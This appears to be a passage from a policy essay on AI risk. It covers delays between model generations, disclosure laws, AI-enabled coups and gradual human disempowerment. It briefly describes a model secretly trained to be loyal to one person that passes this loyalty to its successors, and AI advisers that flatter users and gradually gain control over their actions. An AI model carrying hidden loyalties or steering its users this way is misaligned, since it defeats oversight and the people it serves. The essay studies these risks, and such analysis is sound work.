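Neither figure measures what happened in those 18 months. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure, so it is difficult to tell whether the four-month trend is continuing. Being able to do longer tasks doesn't make a model proportionally more dangerous.

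A law that passes slowly can still work if legislators write it for models that don't exist yet. The RAISE Act applies to any sufficiently large developer, whatever its models can do by 2027. The delay does more harm when legislators wait for clear evidence of a danger before they begin. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes this as a dilemma for his own company, Anthropic. While the dangers were hypothetical, Anthropic supported only disclosure rules because it feared stricter laws would miss the real risks. He now thinks the dangers have arrived and policy is at least a year behind.

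### A waiting period between generations

Amodei's proposed waiting period would directly slow recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's 14-day trial of it starts once the company has trained a model that advances the frontier. During those 14 days, the company can't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. It may lengthen the trial over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could substantially extend.

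The 14-day rule exempts a lot. During the wait, Anthropic can use the new model for safety and security research or sell it to customers. It can also keep using older models for capability research, and the rule doesn't apply to new models that don't advance the frontier. The safety exemption is sensible because it gives safety researchers a short head start. But some research is hard to classify. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful.

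Suppose a company trains a new frontier model every 90 days and needs each model's help to start the next. Waiting 14 days before using each new model would lengthen the cycle to 104 days and slow the company by 13%. Waiting 90 days would halve its speed. The real effect would be smaller, since older models could do some of the work in the meantime.

Häggström's complaint that 14 days is far too short is therefore reasonable if the aim is to slow AI substantially. He also objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer period unless competitors have to do the same. Amodei argues that even a short delay stops a new model from immediately starting on its successor. It would also give evaluators a couple of weeks to find problems before the model could pass them on.

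Companies might also avoid the rule by changing how they train. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain updates Agent-2 every day and never really finishes training it. A company that worked this way could claim that the waiting period had never begun, or that each day's version was only slightly better than the last. Congress could close this loophole by starting the waiting period whenever a model's measured capability rises by a set amount, though METR is finding that kind of measurement harder to make.

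### Seizing power without soldiers

A small group that controls the best AI could also use it to take over a country. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, analyzes this danger. Until now, anyone seizing power has needed soldiers to occupy buildings and officials to run the government, and those people could refuse. In August 1991, elite Soviet troops declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Gorbachev collapsed within days. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, lawmakers voted it down within hours. The country's Constitutional Court later partly credited soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly. If AI could do the jobs of soldiers, police and officials, a leader would no longer need their consent.

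Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him rather than the law. An executive or engineer could secretly train a model to be loyal to them, and it could pass that loyalty on to the successors it helps build. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan, hack and design weapons while their opponents relied on weaker models. Automated research makes all of these easier, because a company can quickly get far ahead with few employees watching.

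Amodei similarly fears that a fully automated drone army could follow unlawful orders that trained soldiers would be more likely to reject. He wants autonomous weapons to be subject to courts, legislation and senior human overseers. He also runs one of the few companies whose leaders might one day have the opportunity that Davidson and colleagues describe.

This danger would remain even if AI did what its owners wanted. Even in the more hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, an oversight committee of chief executives and government officials, including the president, ends up controlling the AIs, according to a Lawfare interview about the scenario. If such a group used AI to stay in power forever, that would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

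No army can yet do without people, and replacing most of its soldiers with machines would take years and be hard to hide. Voters and legislators would probably have more warning of this than of a sudden advance in AI research. But governments might build automated forces openly, for ordinary military reasons. A later leader could then misuse them, and might not have to build anything new to stage a coup.

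Developers could train AI to refuse unlawful orders, as a good soldier would, and a well-trained model might even be more dependable than a frightened conscript. But military customers may not want this. An appeals court upheld Anthropic's supply chain designation partly because the company might design Claude to refuse tasks its contract allowed. A contract limited to lawful uses should not cover helping with a coup, but somebody still has to decide what is lawful while the orders are being given.

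Competition also offers some protection, since anyone plotting to misuse AI would face opponents with AI nearly as good as their own. This protection would disappear if one company gained a large lead, or if the government merged all development into one secret project to guard against theft and accidents. Measures that make it harder for AI to escape can therefore help a few people misuse it.

### Keeping outsiders informed in time

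Legislators and the public can't respond to research they don't know about. California's SB 53 gives developers up to 15 days to report most critical safety incidents to the state. If AI doubles the pace of research, 15 days amounts to a tolerable month of ordinary progress. At the scenario's multiplier of 50, it would amount to about two years of progress on algorithms, and the report could describe a model that the company had already replaced.

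SB 53's confidential summaries of internal risks might also leave the state knowing less than a company's managers. Mowshowitz notes in his post on Amodei's second essay that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its own safety policy, which shows that a company can file one document for the law and rely on another in practice.

Embedded evaluators can check what a company reports, but the company can still limit what the public sees. METR published its findings a week after it finished its work at Anthropic, and they changed some well-informed forecasters' minds. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them.

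Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check. He argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This is a fair reason to keep the details from competitors, but a much weaker one for withholding them from a government agency or a congressional committee, which could read the full report in confidence.

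Employees can raise an alarm sooner than a company can file a formal report or an assessor can finish an 11-week assessment. SB 53 protects them mainly when they tell their managers, the attorney general or federal authorities, rather than a newspaper. That protection would help little if the officials they told already knew about the danger and wanted the work to continue, as in *AI 2027*. A state law can't protect someone who reveals classified information, so the government could silence many employees by classifying their work. Congress could reduce this problem by giving AI researchers with security clearances a protected way to report to its intelligence committees, like the one intelligence agency employees already have.

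## Gradual disempowerment: when institutions no longer need people

People could lose their influence through decisions made openly, with no secret for a whistleblower to expose. For example, a company might replace its accountants with AI, then a tax office might do the same, and each change would be legal and look sensible. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit and his co-authors call the possible result gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as economies, states and cultures come to need people less. They argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could end in an existential catastrophe even if no AI ever tried to seize power.

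Gradual disempowerment would mainly damage the second link, between groups and institutions. Google's engineers could withhold their work, and Trenton's voters could withhold land. If companies and governments could get everything they needed from AI, people could still organize, but they would have little left to withhold.

### How the argument works

Kulveit and colleagues begin by explaining why institutions serve people at all. Companies pay workers because they need the work done, and try to please customers because they need sales. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they have a practical reason to fund schools and listen to complaints. Culture also depends on people, because ideas spread only if someone takes an interest in them and passes them on. Ideas that ruin their followers therefore tend to die out.

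AI could replace people in each of these roles, and a change in one system would make the others less protective.

| System | What it has needed from people | What could replace it | How that affects the other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Work and spending | AI workers, and trade among companies that AI largely runs | People have less money to support politicians, newspapers and artists |
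| State | Taxes, soldiers and officials | Taxes on AI companies, automated forces and automated offices | Governments have less reason to share AI profits or protect human jobs |
| Culture | Creators and an audience | AI-made entertainment, news and companions | People may come to think that AI should make the decisions, and stop asking governments to prevent it |

Competition makes it hard for institutions to keep people in jobs that AI can do faster or for less money. Suppose one insurer pays its staff $40 to settle each claim, while a rival pays $2 for an AI that does it equally well. The first insurer has to charge more or earn less, and it will probably shrink. Similarly, a government that wants human officers to approve every military action may fear that an enemy without this rule will act faster. A manager who sees the danger in replacing people can't avoid it alone. Frontier developers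 give the same reason for continuing to race.

This can happen even if every AI does what it is told. The insurer's AI settles claims exactly as its managers ask, and customers get cheaper insurance. The harm comes from the combined effect of many such decisions, so teaching AI to follow instructions would not be enough to prevent it.

In *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit says people often dismiss the argument by assuming another part of society will solve the problem. Some accept that wages may collapse but expect the state to redistribute income. When he points out that the state will also need people less, they trust democratic culture, and when he questions that, they suggest an economic solution. Kulveit finds each answer reasonable by itself, but he objects that the same cause weakens all three safeguards at once.

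A calculation with invented numbers shows why a common cause matters. Suppose each of three safeguards has a 20% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.2³, or 0.8%. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that AI makes people economically unnecessary. If it does, each safeguard has a 90% chance of failing, and if it doesn't, each has a 2.5% chance. Each safeguard still has a 20% chance of failing overall, but the chance that all three fail is

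0.2 × 0.9³ + 0.8 × 0.025³ ≈ 14.6%,

about 18 times as high. Someone who studies one safeguard at a time would miss this.

Gradual disempowerment might take years rather than generations. Mowshowitz notes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that the process is gradual only in comparison with a sudden AI takeover.

### A general strike in two states

A strike shows how people could lose leverage without losing any rights. In this made-up example, State A gets 80% of its revenue from people's work and spending. State B gets only 20% from them, and the rest comes from AI companies that sell mostly to one another. A general strike then halves people's work and spending in both states. If h is the share of revenue that depends on people and f is the fraction of work and spending they withhold, the government loses a share of its revenue equal to

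h × f.

That is 40% in State A and 10% in State B. If each government has saved one month's revenue and keeps spending as before, its savings last 1/(h × f) months, which is two and a half months in State A and ten in State B. Strikers with three months of savings would outlast State A's government but not State B's.

Recruiting more strikers would not help much in State B. Even if everyone there stopped working and buying, the government would lose 20% of its revenue, compared with the 40% State A would lose in a half-strength strike.

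The US federal government is currently much like State A. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied about 84% of its revenue in 2024, although some of the taxed income came from investments.

Real governments can borrow, and a real general strike would stop hospitals and trains long before the treasury ran out of money. But in a state that needed people as little as State B does, AI might run the trains too. The example also leaves out elections. State B's citizens could still vote their government out if it held an election and accepted the result.

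### Oil states and the intelligence curse

Some governments already get much of their money from oil. Political scientists have long suspected that this makes them less answerable to the public, because a ruler who can sell oil has less need to bargain with taxpayers. In a 2001 study of 113 countries, Michael Ross found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply this idea to AI in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They argue that once AI does most of the valuable work, the people who run states and companies will lose their main reason to invest in everyone else. This need not make people poor. Qatar's citizens, for example, pay no tax on their salaries and get free health care, but they have little say over who governs them.

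Other countries have escaped the pattern. Torvik (2009), in *Why do some resource-abundant countries succeed while others do not?*, finds that resource-rich countries have grown more slowly on average, but says the differences among them are more interesting. For every Nigeria or Venezuela, he writes, there is a Norway or a Botswana. Torvik studies economic growth, but the political evidence is mixed too. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over many decades and found that they did not generally become less democratic as their resource income rose.

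*Benefiting the Resource Rich* (Havro and Santiso, 2011) treats Norway and Chile as examples for poorer countries to learn from. Norway was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found oil in 1969. Botswana is perhaps more encouraging, because it began mining diamonds soon after independence in 1966. Minerals have at times supplied about half of its government's revenue, but in 2024 voters peacefully removed the party that had ruled for 58 years.

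These cases suggest that good institutions can survive a new source of wealth if they are in place early, but the cases are less reassuring about AI. Norway's oil fund pays for roughly a quarter of government spending and taxes pay for most of the rest, so Norway is closer to State A than State B. Botswana has depended more on minerals, but it still needs people to run its mines, offices and army. Every oil state so far has needed people for some of this work, so none of them shows what would happen to a state that didn't need people for any of it.

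### Whether AI replaces workers

The argument would be much weaker if AI mostly helped people do their jobs. So far, its measured effect on employment has been small. In a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, published in February 2026 by Ivan Yotzov, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, more than 80% reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their companies over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years. In March, economists at Anthropic found no clear rise in unemployment among workers in the jobs most exposed to AI, but saw tentative signs that companies were hiring fewer young people for those jobs.

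The clearest sign that AI is replacing people comes from young workers. In a 2025 study of American payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, compared with less exposed work. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and was largely absent where they use it as an assistant. Overhiring by technology companies during the pandemic may explain part of the decline among young programmers.

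Labor's share of income has fallen as well. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in January 2026 that workers outside farming received 53.8% of business output as pay and benefits in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest share since records began in 1947. Kulveit's argument predicts a fall like this, but AI can't be the main cause, because the share has been declining since about 2000, long before companies used chatbots.

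These figures describe AI that still needs a lot of human help, so they don't show what more capable systems would do. Some economists expect people to keep working even if AI becomes better at everything, because computing power is limited and companies will use it where AI's advantage is largest, leaving other tasks to people. That is a good argument that jobs will exist, but it doesn't guarantee good wages. If an AI can do an hour of bookkeeping for $2, a human bookkeeper can't charge much more. Some customers will pay extra for a human nurse or musician, which would preserve part of people's leverage.

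### How much people already delegate

People can also give up influence by letting AI decide for them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. In some, Claude wrote complete messages for delicate personal situations, and the person appeared to send them unchanged. Other people treated Claude as an authority over them. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

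That is rare, but if each of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users had one conversation a week, a rate of one in 10,000 would mean 90,000 severe cases every week. Problematic conversations became more common over time in the data that users submitted as feedback, but the researchers could not establish why. Users tended to rate these conversations more highly than others, which gives companies a commercial reason to allow them.

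The study is only indirect evidence for gradual disempowerment. It covers one company's product and mostly personal decisions, and does not measure how often governments or boards of directors follow AI advice. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, suggests how personal reliance on AI might be connected to gradual disempowerment. He expects people who stop making decisions to lose the skills needed to make them, including ones we tend to consider permanent, such as critical thinking. A government that wanted to return a task to its officials might then find it hard to do so.

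### Whether political power depends on usefulness

David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, thinks democracy spread largely because countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power had stronger armies and economies. British history offers some support. Parliament extended the vote to nearly all men and many women in 1918, after a war effort that had relied on both.

But people's power depends more on whether they can withhold what they provide than on its economic value. Enslaved people in the American South grew the country's most valuable export and had no vote, because their owners could force them to work.

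People can also have political influence without being economically useful. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians protect their pensions because they vote in large numbers. One commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* asked why modern economies support so many people who do not contribute to them. Another answered that workers care about their dependent relatives. Today's workers also expect to need a pension themselves. Both explanations assume that the economy still needs most adults, so the treatment of pensioners is weak evidence about a society whose economy needs hardly anyone.

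Voting rights and laws would not disappear if people lost their jobs. Politicians who need votes have to please voters whether or not those voters have jobs, and constitutions are hard to change. But laws protect people only if someone enforces them. The Soviet constitution of 1936 promised freedom of speech, and the officials and police who could have honored that promise did not. Replacing officials and police with machines would make it easier to ignore an election result or stage a coup.

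The British monarchy shows how formal authority can outlast real power. The country's tax agency is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has no say in what it collects. Kulveit uses this example to argue that people could become ceremonial rulers of a society that AI runs. A critic replied that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I fought a civil war and was beheaded, and Parliament later drove out James II. If the comparison holds, we should expect people to fight back against losing power to AI too.

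A severe loss of influence would be an existential catastrophe only if it were permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes "permanent" to mean that people have no realistic way to regain their influence. Depending on AI does not prove that the loss is permanent. Modern cities depend on electricity, but voters can still replace the officials who regulate the power companies.

### Whether people would resist

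Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), the most detailed criticism from social science, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technical progress and treat the public as onlookers. These accounts describe many ways one problem makes another worse, but hardly any ways a problem provokes people to stop it.

Jedlička cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm laborers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. He accepts that neither revolt had much lasting direct effect. But the Swing Riots may have helped change the political system. In 2015, the economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that places close to the riots were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831, and Parliament extended the vote to more people the following year.

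Many of the workers AI threatens today are skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing than the Luddites were. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, because European countries have stronger protections for workers and the Chinese government can restrict how companies use AI. This makes disempowerment less likely to happen the same way everywhere. He proposes the term "social singularity" for the point when people's expectations of very advanced AI provoke a reaction strong enough to redirect its development. The votes against data centers in November 2026 were a much smaller reaction, and voters mostly had other motives, but they show that people sometimes oppose a technology before it arrives.

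Kulveit and colleagues did consider revolt, as Jedlička acknowledges, but they expected security forces equipped with AI to contain it. The timing of resistance probably matters most. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike for 148 days and won limits on how studios could use AI. They won because the studios still needed them. If studios could make equally popular films without writers, the same strike would achieve little.

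Jedlička makes no confident forecast. He says that a failed revolt could strengthen the people it targeted, and that disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted it. His criticism is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable, but a weaker reason to expect that resistance will come early enough.

### Owners and AI advisers

Tom Davidson, who also co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, accepts that most people could lose power gradually but doubts that everyone would. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes, he points out that companies would still have human owners after wages disappeared. Those owners would receive the profits and could have AI invest the money for them. If AI systems somehow earned incomes of their own, governments could tax them at more than 50%.

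Davidson also thinks that well-aligned AI would make people harder to disempower. Truthful AI advisers could warn leaders that they were losing control, and everyone could have an AI that represented their political interests. He guesses that disempowerment of all humans despite reliably aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

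This is only partly reassuring for most people. The richest 10% of American households own about 90% of the shares that households hold, and the poorest half own about 1%. If owners kept their power and workers lost theirs, only a few people would still control the future.

Davidson goes further and asks whether it would be bad to let AI decide. People are often selfish and badly informed, so a trustworthy AI might serve their interests better than they do. This could well be true of many decisions. But people would need a way to overrule the AI if its values turned out to be slightly wrong, or if they changed their minds about what they wanted.

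Kulveit mainly replies that ordinary people are unlikely to control the most capable AI advisers, because companies and governments will build them and train them to serve institutional purposes. By the time these advisers exist, he adds, weaker AI will already have changed how those institutions work and reduced their need for people. He and others also answer that ownership depends on a state that enforces it. Someone who lives entirely on dividends cannot earn back lost assets the way a worker can earn back lost savings.

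According to *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), an AI that can only give advice gradually gains control over its user's actions as the user stops questioning what it says. The AI's answers affect how quickly this happens. A developer might therefore test an AI before release, find that no single answer could do much harm, and still miss this danger.

Davidson tried to construct the strongest version of the argument he was criticizing. In it, dozens of companies compete to sell AI, and customers prefer products that flatter them and play down long-term risks. Truthful advisers exist, but most people don't want them. The high ratings in *Who's in Charge?* make this version more plausible, although rating a flattering conversation highly is very different from giving up political power.

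Davidson would leave most work on this problem until later, because a gradual change gives people time to understand it and respond with the help of AI. That would be sensible if people could see the change clearly and still had the power to reverse it. Kulveit argues that the change could become harder to see and to reverse as it proceeds.

### What the remedies would need

#### Measuring influence

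Governments could begin by measuring how much they still depend on people. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of control might go unnoticed until people had already given up their authority. It repeats three research priorities from Kulveit and colleagues: distinguishing useful assistance from harmful replacement, finding the thresholds at which loss of control becomes critical, and testing which countermeasures work. Both the measurement and the research are harder because researchers still lack a precise definition of gradual disempowerment.

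Statistical agencies could already publish the share of public revenue that comes from wages and household spending. It is harder to tell whether an official who approves an AI's recommendation has really made a decision. If officials rarely overrule the AI, it may be because the AI is usually right or because nobody is checking. Airports test whether baggage screeners notice weapons by inserting fake images of them. An auditor could test officials by inserting wrong recommendations, as long as someone caught the mistakes before they harmed anyone. This would require access to the systems of the officials' agency and a law that made the agency respond to poor results.

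#### Keeping human decisions in law

Legislators could reserve some decisions for people. With some exceptions, European data protection law already lets people object when a machine alone makes an important decision about them. But requiring human approval achieves little if the approver has no time to think. An official who handles 500 cases in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each.

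A useful law would therefore have to provide for enough staff and protect officials who overrule the AI. It would also have to bind competitors equally, which for military decisions means an agreement with rival states. But people are sometimes slower and worse at a task than AI, so requiring a human decision in medicine could lead to deaths. Legislators would probably do better to reserve for people a few powers that let them correct everything else, such as making laws, judging election disputes and commanding the police.

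#### Public ownership and shares in AI income

A government could also buy part of the AI industry and distribute its share of the profits, though the payments would depend on how large the industry became. If the US government owned 10% of companies that made $1 trillion a year in combined profits, it could pay each of about 267 million adults roughly $375 a year. If those profits reached $15 trillion, about half the size of today's American economy, the payment would be about $5,600. Replacing most people's wages would take a much larger stake or additional money from high taxes.

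A dividend would replace income but not leverage, because the people receiving it would have nothing to withhold if the government stopped paying. Publicly owned shares in AI companies could give citizens some influence over those companies if citizens or their elected representatives controlled the shares' votes. The government would also have to buy the shares before the companies became powerful enough to refuse.

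Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-financed fund since 1982. In 2016, when oil prices were low, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the dividend's funding, and the state's supreme court later ruled that the legislature and governor could decide how much to pay. The cut made Walker unpopular, and he abandoned his campaign for re-election in 2018. His successor, Mike Dunleavy, had promised to restore the full dividend, but the state has not returned to the amount set by the old formula.
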